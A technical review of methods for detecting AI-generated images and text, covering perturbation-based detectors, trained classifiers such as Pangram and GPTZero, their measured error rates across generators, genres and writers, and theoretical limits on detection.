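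Adapting an encoder can erase the knowledge that made it useful. Zhou and colleagues adapted the Perception Encoder to Stable Diffusion 1.4 images by training a small set of additional weights. Accuracy on Chameleon was 95.9% with the frozen encoder but 63.5% with the adapted one, which had evidently become too specialised in one generator.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that adaptation can help if training stops at the right point. They trained DINOv3 in a similar way, saved checkpoints during training and compared two methods of choosing among them. Performance on held-out images from the training collection was almost useless for choosing, because every checkpoint had an AUROC of about 0.999 there. On five unseen generators, the checkpoint chosen this way had an AUROC of 0.950, worse than the 0.988 of a frozen encoder. The checkpoint chosen by performance on Chameleon, whose images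 came from elsewhere, reached 0.997. A team that retrains its detector therefore needs labelled images from a separate source, in addition to the new training images.

It can also get more out of a generator it already has. Cao and colleagues start from the idea that ordinary prompts and settings produce only a small part of what a generator can make. Their method, PROBE, freezes the detector and adjusts the generator to lower the penalty

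−log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the detector's probability that the image is generated. The generator then produces images that the detector tends to take for photographs. A second penalty keeps each image close to what the unadjusted generator would have made, since the program could otherwise fool the detector with meaningless patterns. Afterwards, the team trains the detector on these difficult images along with ordinary fakes and photographs. The procedure resembles the contest inside a GAN, except that the aim is a better detector.

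One round of PROBE raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 14.6 points for a conventional network and by 6.5 points for a detector based on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Two more rounds with the conventional network added only 1.3 and 0.7 points, so the gains from using a single generator soon shrink. PROBE can fill gaps in the training data before a new generator comes out, but a generator that works differently may leave traces that the old one never produces.

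The images used to choose among saved copies of a classifier also go out of date. FOX used Chameleon, released in December 2024, for this choice. Its average AUROC was 0.961 on all 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after Chameleon. The average for DINO-MAC, another DINOv3-based detector trained on the same images as FOX, fell from 0.915 to 0.856.

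## Measuring how scores change under small perturbations

Retraining a classifier to detect a new generator's images requires examples of them, which a team may not have yet. Perturbation methods, which researchers call training-free or zero-shot, need no generated examples. A program scores an item, alters it slightly, scores it again and compares the change with a threshold. It often averages the change over many alterations, because any single one may have an unusual effect. The scores come from a reference network trained for another purpose, such as representing pictures or predicting text.

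An item's perturbation sensitivity is how much its score changes when the item is slightly altered. For images, researchers hope that a network trained on photographs produces more stable embeddings for photographs than for generated images. For text, they hope that a language model assigns a higher probability to its own wording than to slightly reworded copies.

### Adding noise to an image

He, Chen and Ho (2024), in *RIGID*, introduced the image detector that most later work builds on. Its reference network is DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. RIGID checks an image *x* in four steps:

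1. DINOv2 turns the image into an embedding, *f*(*x*).
2. The program adds a small random number to every pixel value, and DINOv2 turns this noised copy into a second embedding, *f*(*x* + λδ). Here δ is random noise from a bell curve and λ sets its strength.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.
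4. It flags the image if the similarity is at or below a threshold ε.

The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). As a two-dimensional example, suppose noise moves a photograph's embedding from (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9) and a generated picture's embedding from (4, 3) to (3, 4). The photograph's similarity is (3 × 3.1 + 4 × 3.9) / (5 × 4.982), or 0.9996, and the generated picture's is 24/25, or 0.96. A threshold of 0.98 would pass the photograph and flag the generated picture.

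He and colleagues set the threshold using only genuine images, so that, for example, 95% of them pass. With 1,000 photographs, the threshold is roughly the 50th-lowest similarity. This keeps the false positive rate near 5% for photographs of the same kind, but it doesn't measure the true positive rate, because they used no generated images.

He et al. prove that the score obtained by adding noise to an image in effect measures how steeply the similarity changes around it. The method relies on their observation that these changes are steeper around generated images, which the proof does not explain.

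### Altering the network instead

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) adds noise to the network's weights rather than to the image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. It should be low for photographs if the network has trained on a great many of them, so small changes to the weights should hardly affect their embeddings. The method, WePe (weight perturbation), adds noise to only the first 19 of DINOv2's 24 blocks of layers, because altering the last ones changes the embeddings of photographs too much. It compares the image's embeddings from the original and altered networks and flags the image as generated if their similarity is low.

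The paper defines an image's sensitivity as

sen(*x*) = ‖∇_θ *f*(*x*; θ)‖²_F

where θ stands for the network's weights. The expression takes the rate at which each number in the embedding changes with each weight, squares all these rates and adds them up. If an embedding had one number and the network two weights, with rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the sensitivity would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Weight noise with a small variance σ² moves the embedding by an expected squared distance of about σ² × sen(*x*).

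The paper's theorem is that natural images have, on average, at most the sensitivity of generated ones:

average of sen(*x*) over natural images ≤ average of sen(*x*) over generated images

The proof assumes that the weight noise is small enough for the embedding to change in proportion to it. It also assumes that training ended at a "flat minimum", where small weight changes barely matter, and takes this to mean that the average sensitivity on the training photographs is about zero. With enough training photographs, the average is also about zero on new photographs. Sensitivity is a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so its average on generated images, which lie outside the training data, must be at least zero.

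That last step would work for any set of images, including more photographs, and it allows the gap to be zero. The flat-minimum assumption also fits poorly with the paper's measurements, in which altering the nineteenth block alone reduced the average similarity for natural images to 0.715. The theorem therefore formalizes the idea but does not show that it works, so the evidence for WePe comes from its experiments.

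Both methods did well on older generators. The ImageNet test covers nine generators of everyday subjects, and the LSUN-Bedroom test covers seven generators of bedroom pictures. The generators range from early GANs to pre-2024 diffusion models. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Test set | RIGID, measured by its developers | RIGID, measured by WePe's developers | WePe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.867 | 0.836 | 0.880 |
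| LSUN-Bedroom | 0.877 | 0.852 | 0.880 |

RIGID's results on ImageNet ranged from 0.94 for BigGAN, an older GAN, to 0.72 for the diffusion model DiT. He and colleagues warn that training-free methods perform poorly on high-quality images. WePe did worse on Stable Diffusion, averaging 70.9% accuracy across 16 versions and related models, even with the threshold that best separated the two groups of scores.

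### Opposite directions from the same layer

The choice of alteration can matter as much as the choice of detector. *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models* (Tsai, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compares noise with blur. With a large version of DINOv2, noise gave an AUROC of 0.926 on general subjects but 0.629 on faces, while blur gave 0.659 on general subjects and 0.914 on faces. The paper's own detector, MINDER, measures the change each alteration causes and uses the smaller one.

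Part of the difference comes from fine detail, which blur removes. On one set of generated faces, adding up how much blur changed the pixels gave an AUROC of 0.986 without any reference network, so those fakes evidently had more fine detail than the real faces. On images from two GenImage generators, the same method gave an AUROC of 0.221, so there the photographs had more detail.

Detection also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. RIGID uses the network's final embedding, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, got better results from the thirteenth of 24 layers in CLIP, the network that learned from captions. They blurred each image and flagged it as fake if the blur changed its embedding a lot. On Forensics Small, a test set with 278,000 fakes from 4,803 generators, their method reached an AUROC of 0.891,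 compared with 0.638 for RIGID. They used labelled images to find the best layer, so the method still depends on some training data.

Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, use the same version of CLIP and the same layer, but they add noise that contains only fine detail instead of blurring the image, and they flag the image if its embedding moves only a little. They argue that photographs have more varied fine detail for this noise to disrupt. Two successful detectors can therefore use the same layer but flag opposite responses, depending on whether the alteration removes or adds fine detail.

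Sonoda and Srinivasan also test on fairly recent generators. OpenFake, their set with the most generators, covers 34, the newest from 2025. The middle column below shows a detector that alters images by cropping them.

| Generator | RIGID | Cropping | Fine-detail noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1 | 0.512 | 0.543 | 0.857 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.467 | 0.572 | 0.918 |
| Midjourney 7 | 0.636 | 0.723 | 0.877 |
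| Grok-2 image | 0.503 | 0.298 | 0.700 |
| Recraft v2 | 0.322 | 0.668 | 0.960 |
| Average of all 34 | 0.536 | 0.658 | 0.881 |

RIGID and MINDER both average 0.536, barely better than chance. The fine-detail method does much better, at 0.881, but that figure may be somewhat optimistic because the method used the noise level and layer that worked best on OpenFake. Sonoda and Srinivasan leave the choice of a threshold to future work.

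### The June 2026 audit

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested such settings on their own versions of RIGID and AEROBLADE. AEROBLADE measures reconstruction error, as DIRE does, but uses only Stable Diffusion's VAE and no trained classifier. They changed one setting at a time and used the same 800 photographs and 700 fakes throughout, with 100 fakes from each of seven GenImage generators. As a control, they measured each image's distance to the most similar photographs in a separate collection, which gave an AUROC of only about 0.57.

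The direction of RIGID's score depended on the noise level. The table shows the average similarity between original and noised embeddings, with the AUROC in brackets. Noise levels are on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Source | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.389 |
| BigGAN | 0.962 (0.967) | 0.811 (0.933) | 0.418 (0.446) |
| Midjourney | 0.988 (0.787) | 0.938 (0.589) | 0.499 (0.341) |
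| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.995 (0.534) | 0.957 (0.405) | 0.650 (0.149) |

At the middle noise level, Stable Diffusion images moved less than photographs, so the detector ranked the generated images as more likely to be genuine. The same happened with Wukong, a related generator. At the lowest level, images from all seven generators moved more than photographs, as expected, though Stable Diffusion's only slightly more. At the highest level, images from six of the seven moved less. The choice of layer also affected whether generated images moved more or less than photographs. With noise at 0.05, the AUROC for the generator VQDM was 0.831 with the final layer and 0.480 with a middle one.

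A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because a reversed sign would have affected every generator, and a second run with fresh noise gave almost the same scores. With 100 images per generator, the margin of error on each AUROC is roughly 0.06, far too small to explain a fall to 0.149. Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion's VAE produces locally smooth images that noise disturbs less, but they haven't proved it. Sonoda and Srinivasan also found that RIGID scored below chance on AI-altered images from each of five diffusion models, averaging 0.418.

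He and colleagues had concluded that RIGID is "not a hyperparameter-sensitive method" because its average precision stayed at or above 80% over a wide range of noise levels. An overall figure can hide reversals like these. In the audit, RIGID's overall AUROC of 0.69 at a noise level of 0.05 combines results ranging from 0.41 to 0.93.

Preparing the images differently changed the results of the AEROBLADE-style score just as much. Compared with cropping alone, resizing each image to 512 pixels before cropping raised the AUROC for BigGAN from 0.528 to 0.911 but lowered it for Midjourney from 0.989 to 0.834. The score also requires a second network to measure how different two images look. Replacing one standard choice, AlexNet, with another, VGG-16, raised the overall AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825, a larger gain than many published improvements.

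The AlexNet version seemed to improve with heavier compression, rising from 0.740 to 0.762, but about half of this rise came from GenImage's mixture of JPEG and PNG files. When Zhou and Wang first saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95, the rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and almost all of what remained came from BigGAN. After this correction, the VGG-16 version fell from 0.835 to 0.775 under heavy compression, as expected. RIGID hardly changed (0.682 to 0.675). Its reversal on Stable Diffusion images remained after the correction, so the file formats hadn't caused it.

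Averaging RIGID with the VGG-16 version of the AEROBLADE-style score gave 0.829, slightly less than the 0.835 of the VGG-16 version alone, even though the two scores fail on different generators. The average was lower because RIGID's scores pointed in the wrong direction on Stable Diffusion images.

A change to the noise, the layer, the network or the resizing step requires a new threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.98 might suit a noise level of 0.01, where photographs average 0.995, but at a noise level of 0.05 it would flag most photographs.

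Genuine photographs alone aren't enough to check a detector. With noise at 0.05 and a threshold that passes 95% of genuine photographs, RIGID might well flag a smaller share of Stable Diffusion images than of genuine ones. Reversing the score would make it fail on BigGAN images instead. Zhou and Wang therefore recommend checking whether generated images score higher or lower than genuine ones for each family of generators before using any threshold, reporting results for each generator, and saving all test images in the same format. Following this advice requires generated images, so a training-free method loses part of its advantage.

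The audit covers only older generators, one source of photographs and one version of DINOv2. It measures AUROC rather than how well a threshold chosen on one set of images works on another. It shows that these settings can reverse a result, but its exact figures may not apply to other collections.

### Rewording a text

A program can't add faint noise to a sentence, but it can reword it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare the probability of a passage *x* with the average for its reworded copies:

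*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(reworded copy)

Here *p*(*x*) is the product of the probabilities that a language model gives each token. To make a copy, a second model, T5, removes random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone and fills the gaps. The program makes about 100 copies and computes *d*. It then divides *d* by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities and flags the passage if the result is above a threshold.

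The example below uses three copies of each sentence and invented log probabilities.

| Sentence from a model | log *p* | Sentence from a person | log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The match was cancelled because of heavy rain. | −16 | Rain ate the match, and nobody much minded. | −38 |
| The match was **postponed** because of heavy rain. | −17 | Rain **stopped** the match, and nobody much minded. | −33 |
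| The **game** was cancelled because of heavy rain. | −18 | Rain ate the match, and nobody **really cared**. | −36 |
| The match was cancelled because of **strong winds**. | −19 | Rain ate the **picnic**, and nobody much minded. | −45 |

The copies of the model's sentence average −18, so *d* is 2. Their standard deviation is 1, so the final score is also 2. The copies of the person's sentence average −38, the same as the original, so the score is 0.

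A language model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of probability because the program that writes it favours likely tokens. Most small changes then replace a likely phrase with a less likely one. People choose words for other reasons, so rewording can make their text more or less probable. If log probability were the height of a landscape, the model's text would be near a hilltop, where every step leads down. A person's text would more often be on a slope, where steps up and down cancel out. In one dimension, with *f* as the height and *h* as the length of a step,

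*f*(*x*) − [*f*(*x* + *h*) + *f*(*x* − *h*)] / 2 ≈ −*h*² *f*″(*x*) / 2

which is positive at a peak and zero on an even slope. Mitchell and colleagues show that *d* approximates the same quantity across many directions at once. The copies have to be plausible English, because random word swaps would lower the probability of almost any text.

DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on news articles, 0.92 on Wikipedia-style passages and 0.97 on stories in tests with five models released between 2019 and 2022. In these tests, the model that wrote each generated text also scored it, which is rarely possible with an anonymous passage.

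### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

Scoring a hundred copies is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, keep the passage as it is and ask, at each position, how the actual token compares with the alternatives the model might have chosen there. The score is

*d* = (log *p*(*x*) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when the program draws an alternative token at every position. The model needs to read the passage only once, which cut one set of tests from 22 hours to four minutes.

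Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and at each position the model gives three candidates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The expected log probability, μ, is −18.0, and the standard deviation, σ, is 2.5. Text that always uses the most likely candidate has a log probability of −10.2 and a score of 3.1. Text that uses the candidates 12, 6 and 2 times, in proportion to their probabilities, scores 0. Bao and colleagues found typical scores of about 3 for generated text and 0 for human text. But a program that draws tokens exactly according to the scoring model's probabilities also scores about 0 on average, so the test depends on generated text favouring likely tokens more strongly than that, as it does at a low temperature.

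When the same model wrote and scored the text, Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which other models had to score, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.934 and DetectGPT 0.723. Companies with closed models often reveal only some of the probabilities that the test needs. For the word after "President", for example, a company might reveal probabilities of 37% for "Joe", 24% for "Biden" and 11% for "Donald", but not how the remaining 28% is divided among other words. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities so that Fast-DetectGPT can use such models.

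Binoculars, from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), compares two models instead of perturbing anything. An observer model measures how surprising the passage is. A performer model then predicts the next token at each position, and the observer measures how surprising those predictions are. The score is the ratio

Σᵢ −log *p*_obs(*x*ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σᵥ −*p*_perf(*v*) log *p*_obs(*v*)

where *x*ᵢ is the actual token at position *i* and *v* runs over the vocabulary. A low ratio suggests a model, because the actual words surprise the observer less than another model's predictions would.

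The denominator corrects for odd subjects. If someone asks a model for a recipe in the style of a shipping forecast, the answer contains many surprising words, and the detector doesn't have the request that explains them. Suppose the recipe has an average surprise of 3.6 per token, while ordinary human text might have 3.0. Surprise alone would then make the recipe look human-written. But if the performer's predictions for the recipe have an average surprise of 4.5, its ratio is 0.8, which is lower than the ratio of 1.15 for the human text, where the predictions average 2.6.

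*SPADE* (2026) describes a newer kind of perturbation method called NTS, which scores the same text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference between the two scores.

Results on a generator from 2025 are much weaker than the early ones. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) tested Fast-DetectGPT and DetectGPT on text from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its lighter version. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.85 on passages the models had generated, but only 0.59 to 0.66 on passages they had polished or rewritten. DetectGPT's was 0.63 to 0.67 on generated passages and below 0.59 on the rest. Polishing leaves much of a person's wording in place, so part of the drop from generated to polished passages occurs because the polished text is only partly AI-written.

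### Fit to the reference network

Perturbation sensitivity measures how well an item fits what the reference network has learned. It can be evidence of origin only as long as generated and genuine items differ in how well they fit.

WePe is worse at detecting generated images that more closely resemble real photographs. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* measured how far each generator's bedroom pictures were from real ones in DINOv2's embeddings, using a standard distance called FID. WePe's AUROC was 0.74 for the diffusion model ADM, which had an FID of 18, and 0.95 for Projected GAN, which had an FID of 133. The paper acknowledges that the gap between generated and real images may narrow further.

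How well a perturbation works also depends on how the network was trained. DINOv2 was trained to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image, and *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) bases its detector on that property. A network trained differently may have no useful sensitivity. Sonoda and Srinivasan tried their noise on a small version of DINOv3 and got an AUROC of 0.502, which is about chance, although larger versions of DINOv3 work very well with trained classifiers. Evidently, an embedding can contain traces of an image's origin that don't affect its stability.

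An image's subject may also affect its score. In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on whole-image embeddings of real cats and generated dogs. It did far worse on generated cats and real dogs, so it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs. This is only indirect evidence about sensitivity scores, which often use the same kind of embedding but involve no such training. If photographs of one subject are naturally less stable under perturbation than those of another, a threshold set on the more stable subject will wrongly flag too many photographs of the less stable one.

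Perturbation methods wrongly flag genuine images that are unlike the network's training data. This is documented for WePe, which couldn't distinguish human-made cartoons from generated images because perturbation moved the cartoons' embeddings so much. Scans, medical images and unusual artistic styles could plausibly cause the same problem, so the genuine images used to set a threshold should include them.

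With text, the error runs the other way, and human writing is at risk of being flagged when it fits the model too well. A famous speech probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so almost any rewording makes it less probable, and DetectGPT would give it a high score. Standard legal phrases and form letters carry a similar risk. Fast-DetectGPT allows for predictable passages by subtracting μ, but this doesn't fully protect them. Suppose someone copies a standard contract of 1,000 tokens, and at every position the model gives the correct token a probability of 99% and one alternative 1%. The score is √1,000 × √(0.01/0.99), or about 3.2, which is as high as for typical generated text. A 50-token extract would score only 0.7, so longer copied passages are more likely to be mistaken for generated text.

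## Training a classifier to recognise machine-written text

A perturbation score wrongly flags copied contracts as machine-written because it measures little more than how predictable a text is. A classifier trained on data that includes human-written contracts can learn other differences between them and generated ones. Much like an image classifier, it is a neural network that learns to score generated texts higher than human-written ones. It doesn't need a watermark, but its error rate can only be found by testing.

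Most of the recent tests include two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Pangram comes from a New York company founded in 2023. GPTZero's first version measured how surprising a text's words were and how much the surprise varied. The current version is a neural network trained on human-written and AI-generated texts, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

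### Matched pairs and hard negatives

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram's founders built an early version of their classifier. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. To keep the classifier from relying on subject or length, they had a language model write a "mirror" of each human text they used, which matched it in both. For an 80-word, four-star restaurant review, they asked for another four-star review of the same restaurant in about 80 words. They also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", which would have identified the text as machine-written.

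Adding random pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples per genre. Even with a million examples in total, accuracy didn't rise above 98%, apparently because most pairs were too easy for the network to learn anything new from them. Emi and Spero therefore ran the classifier on their pool of human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged, which are called hard negatives. They added up to 10,000 of these per genre to the training set, along with a mirror of each, and retrained the classifier. They repeated this until the classifier stopped improving.

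The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on human-written documents kept out of this process, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. These are the company's own figures, and most of the test documents came from the same kinds of sources as the training set, where a classifier should do best.

As with images, a team can set the threshold using only genuine items, in this case human writing. Writing from before ChatGPT is plentiful, so the team can measure the false positive rate quite precisely. The true positive rate is harder to measure. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* points out that testers have to generate the AI texts themselves, and these may be easier to catch than texts generated by people who want to pass them off as their own.

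Detectors also need a minimum length of text, because a few words contain little evidence. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* recommends more than a couple of hundred words in complete sentences. It reports a false positive rate of 0.001% for scientific abstracts but 0.23% for recipes, so the detector still flags some formulaic human writing as machine-written.

Pangram splits a long document into segments and labels each one as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. In October 2026 it labelled 99% of a prize-winning Spanish-language novel as AI-generated. Pérez Colomé and Llaneras (2026) explain in *Can one AI tell if another has written a novel?* that the 99% is the share of the text given that label, not the probability that the verdict is right.

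### Error rates by length and genre

A widely cited 2023 study tested 14 text detectors and found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. Companies now advertise near-perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites claims of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.76% average accuracy for GPTZero.

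Independent tests largely support these claims for long texts that a model wrote in full from a simple prompt. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The TPR ranges below show the lowest and highest results across the four models.

| Genre | Average words | Pangram FPR | Pangram TPR | GPTZero FPR | GPTZero TPR |
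|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 100% | 0.5% | 96.8–100% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 99.7–100% | 1.0% | 98.3–100% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 99.0–100% | 0.5% | 95.5–100% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 98.0–100% | 1.0% | 93.0–98.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 99.5–100% | 2.4% | 95.0–99.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught 97% to 99% of the generated ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and caught 97% to 99.8% of the generated ones. A third commercial detector, Originality.ai, had an FPR of 0.1%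 but caught only 63% of one model's passages. GPTZero later reran the test with its December 2025 version and reported one false positive and a TPR of 99.3%, which would put it level with Pangram.

Both detectors did worse on passages of fewer than 50 words. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. In the three genres other than news, Pangram caught at least 93% of each model's short passages, while GPTZero caught as few as 80%. Results for short news passages were worse, but they seem to be based on only nine passages per model. Originality.ai refused some of the short passages, which is arguably safer.

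Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as machine-written, while Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human fiction. Of 297 passages that models wrote from a simple prompt, Pangram missed none and GPTZero missed two. The models wrote another 297 passages imitating the style of a real author after seeing five examples of the author's work. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations and GPTZero missed 11%. Both detectors did worst on scientific writing, missing about a quarter of the imitations, compared with 1% to 2% for fiction.

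Pérez Colomé and Llaneras cite a compilation of 17 studies in which Pangram wrongly flagged 49 of 36,282 human-written texts, or 0.14%. At that rate, if 2% of the texts a platform receives are generated and the detector catches 98% of them, about 93% of its flags would be correct. However, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* that Pangram labelled 44% of Melville's novel as AI-written when he submitted it in blocks. His test was informal and covered only one book, and its result is hard to reconcile with that of Jabarian and Imas, who found no false positives in a thousand excerpts from older novels.

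Good results for one detector don't show that another is accurate. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that some detectors classified every human text correctly, while others got every one wrong. In Jabarian and Imas's test, an old open-source classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written. Newer open systems do better. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the open-source detector ImBD tied with Originality.ai at 0.897 on a combined score, behind Pangram at 0.982 and GPTZero at 0.909.

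### Mixed human and machine writing

Most of these tests use texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but people often ask a model to revise their own draft. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were for such revisions.

Detectors agree less on ordinary published writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. With "mixed" verdicts counted as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI. Nobody knows for certain how these articles were written, and some may well contain both human and AI writing, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

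Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) developed *EditLens*, which estimates how much AI editing a text contains. Pangram 3.0 builds on this method. They had AI models edit human texts and measured how much each edited version differed from the original. They then trained a network to estimate this difference from the edited version alone. One open version classifies text scoring below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as AI-generated, and anything in between as AI-edited.

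Text that is partly human and partly machine-written is the hardest to recognise. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found no consistent style in AI-edited texts, although they contained some telltale words, such as "notably", which was 27 times as common as in human writing. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) compared methods for classifying Korean texts as human, mixed or machine-written, and most performed close to chance.

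Attempts to catch texts that mix human and AI writing also produce more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors labelled few of these essays "AI". Counting GPTZero's "mixed" label as well, and accepting lower-confidence verdicts, raised its false positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when its "mixed" label was counted.

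Segment labels are a poor guide to who wrote which paragraph. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the commentator Freddie deBoer reports that Pangram's label for a passage could change with the text around it. In his tests, it labelled generated text as entirely human when he embedded it in human writing, and human text as entirely AI when he embedded it in generated writing. This is one person's experiment, but a network that processes a passage together with its neighbouring text could easily behave this way.

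### Non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of them. The likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use common words in common combinations. This makes their text, like the text of contracts, easy for a language model to predict, and many early detectors treated predictability as a sign of AI. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that OpenAI held back a detector partly because it might harm students who write in a second language.

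Training on essays by language learners seems to have removed most of this bias from Pangram. Emi and Spero had about 165,000 such texts in their pool. They report no false positives on the 91 TOEFL essays or on 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and a false positive rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by university students in Asia. GPTZero's 2023 version flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays. The results on the larger samples are reassuring, but they come from the vendor and don't apply to detectors trained mainly on text by native writers. A school that relies on a detector should therefore test it on earlier work by its own students.

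A classifier can also miss machine-written text more often in some fields than in others. In a test on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten, Pangram missed 45% of those in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

### New models

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba each reduce the same 4,000 pre-ChatGPT abstracts to key points and write them out again. They then trained classifiers on text from different selections of these models and set each classifier's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%.

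Classifiers trained on text from the model they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. Classifiers trained only on a company's earlier models usually did well too, catching more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new releases. For the other two, they caught only 26.6% (GPT-5) and 3.8% (Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23). The time between releases didn't explain these failures on its own, since a classifier trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8.

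Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each model used each word, scoring the difference between models from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no words in common). The larger the difference between two models, the worse a classifier trained on one did on text from the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). This applied in both directions, and classifiers trained on OpenAI's three newest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A company that trains its classifier only on text from current models will therefore start to miss text from older ones.

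Covering every model at once involves a trade-off, which is clearest for Muse-Glimmer.

| Detector | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Meta's earlier models | 1% | 3.8% |
| Trained on Muse-Glimmer | 1% | 97.4% |
| 23 separate classifiers, where one flag is enough | 11.9% | 98.6% |
| One classifier trained on all 23 models | 0.8% | 66.2% |
| Pangram | 0.02% | 20% |

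With a 1% false positive rate each and independent errors, the 23 separate classifiers would together flag 21% of human abstracts (1 − 0.99²³). The actual figure is lower because they often flag the same abstracts, but one author in eight would still be falsely accused. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram has since replaced the version in this test, so its current figures may differ.

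### The limit on any detector

Retraining can fix a detector that hasn't seen a new model. It could not help if the model wrote exactly as people do. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this observation into a mathematical limit. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and model writing:

TV = ½ Σₛ |*m*(*s*) − *h*(*s*)|

Here *m*(*s*) is the probability that the model writes the text *s*, *h*(*s*) is the probability that a person does, and the sum covers all possible texts. TV is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if people and the model never write the same text. Suppose a question has only three possible answers. People give them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a model gives them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. TV is then ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

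TV is also the largest gap that any detector can achieve between its TPR and its FPR. In the example, a detector that flags the first answer catches 60% of the model's texts and wrongly flags 50% of people's. No other rule gives a larger gap. The TPR can therefore never exceed FPR + TV, and the area under the best possible curve gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not far above chance. With a TV of 0.5, it is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, but even then the detector could catch no more than 51% of generated texts at an FPR of 1%.

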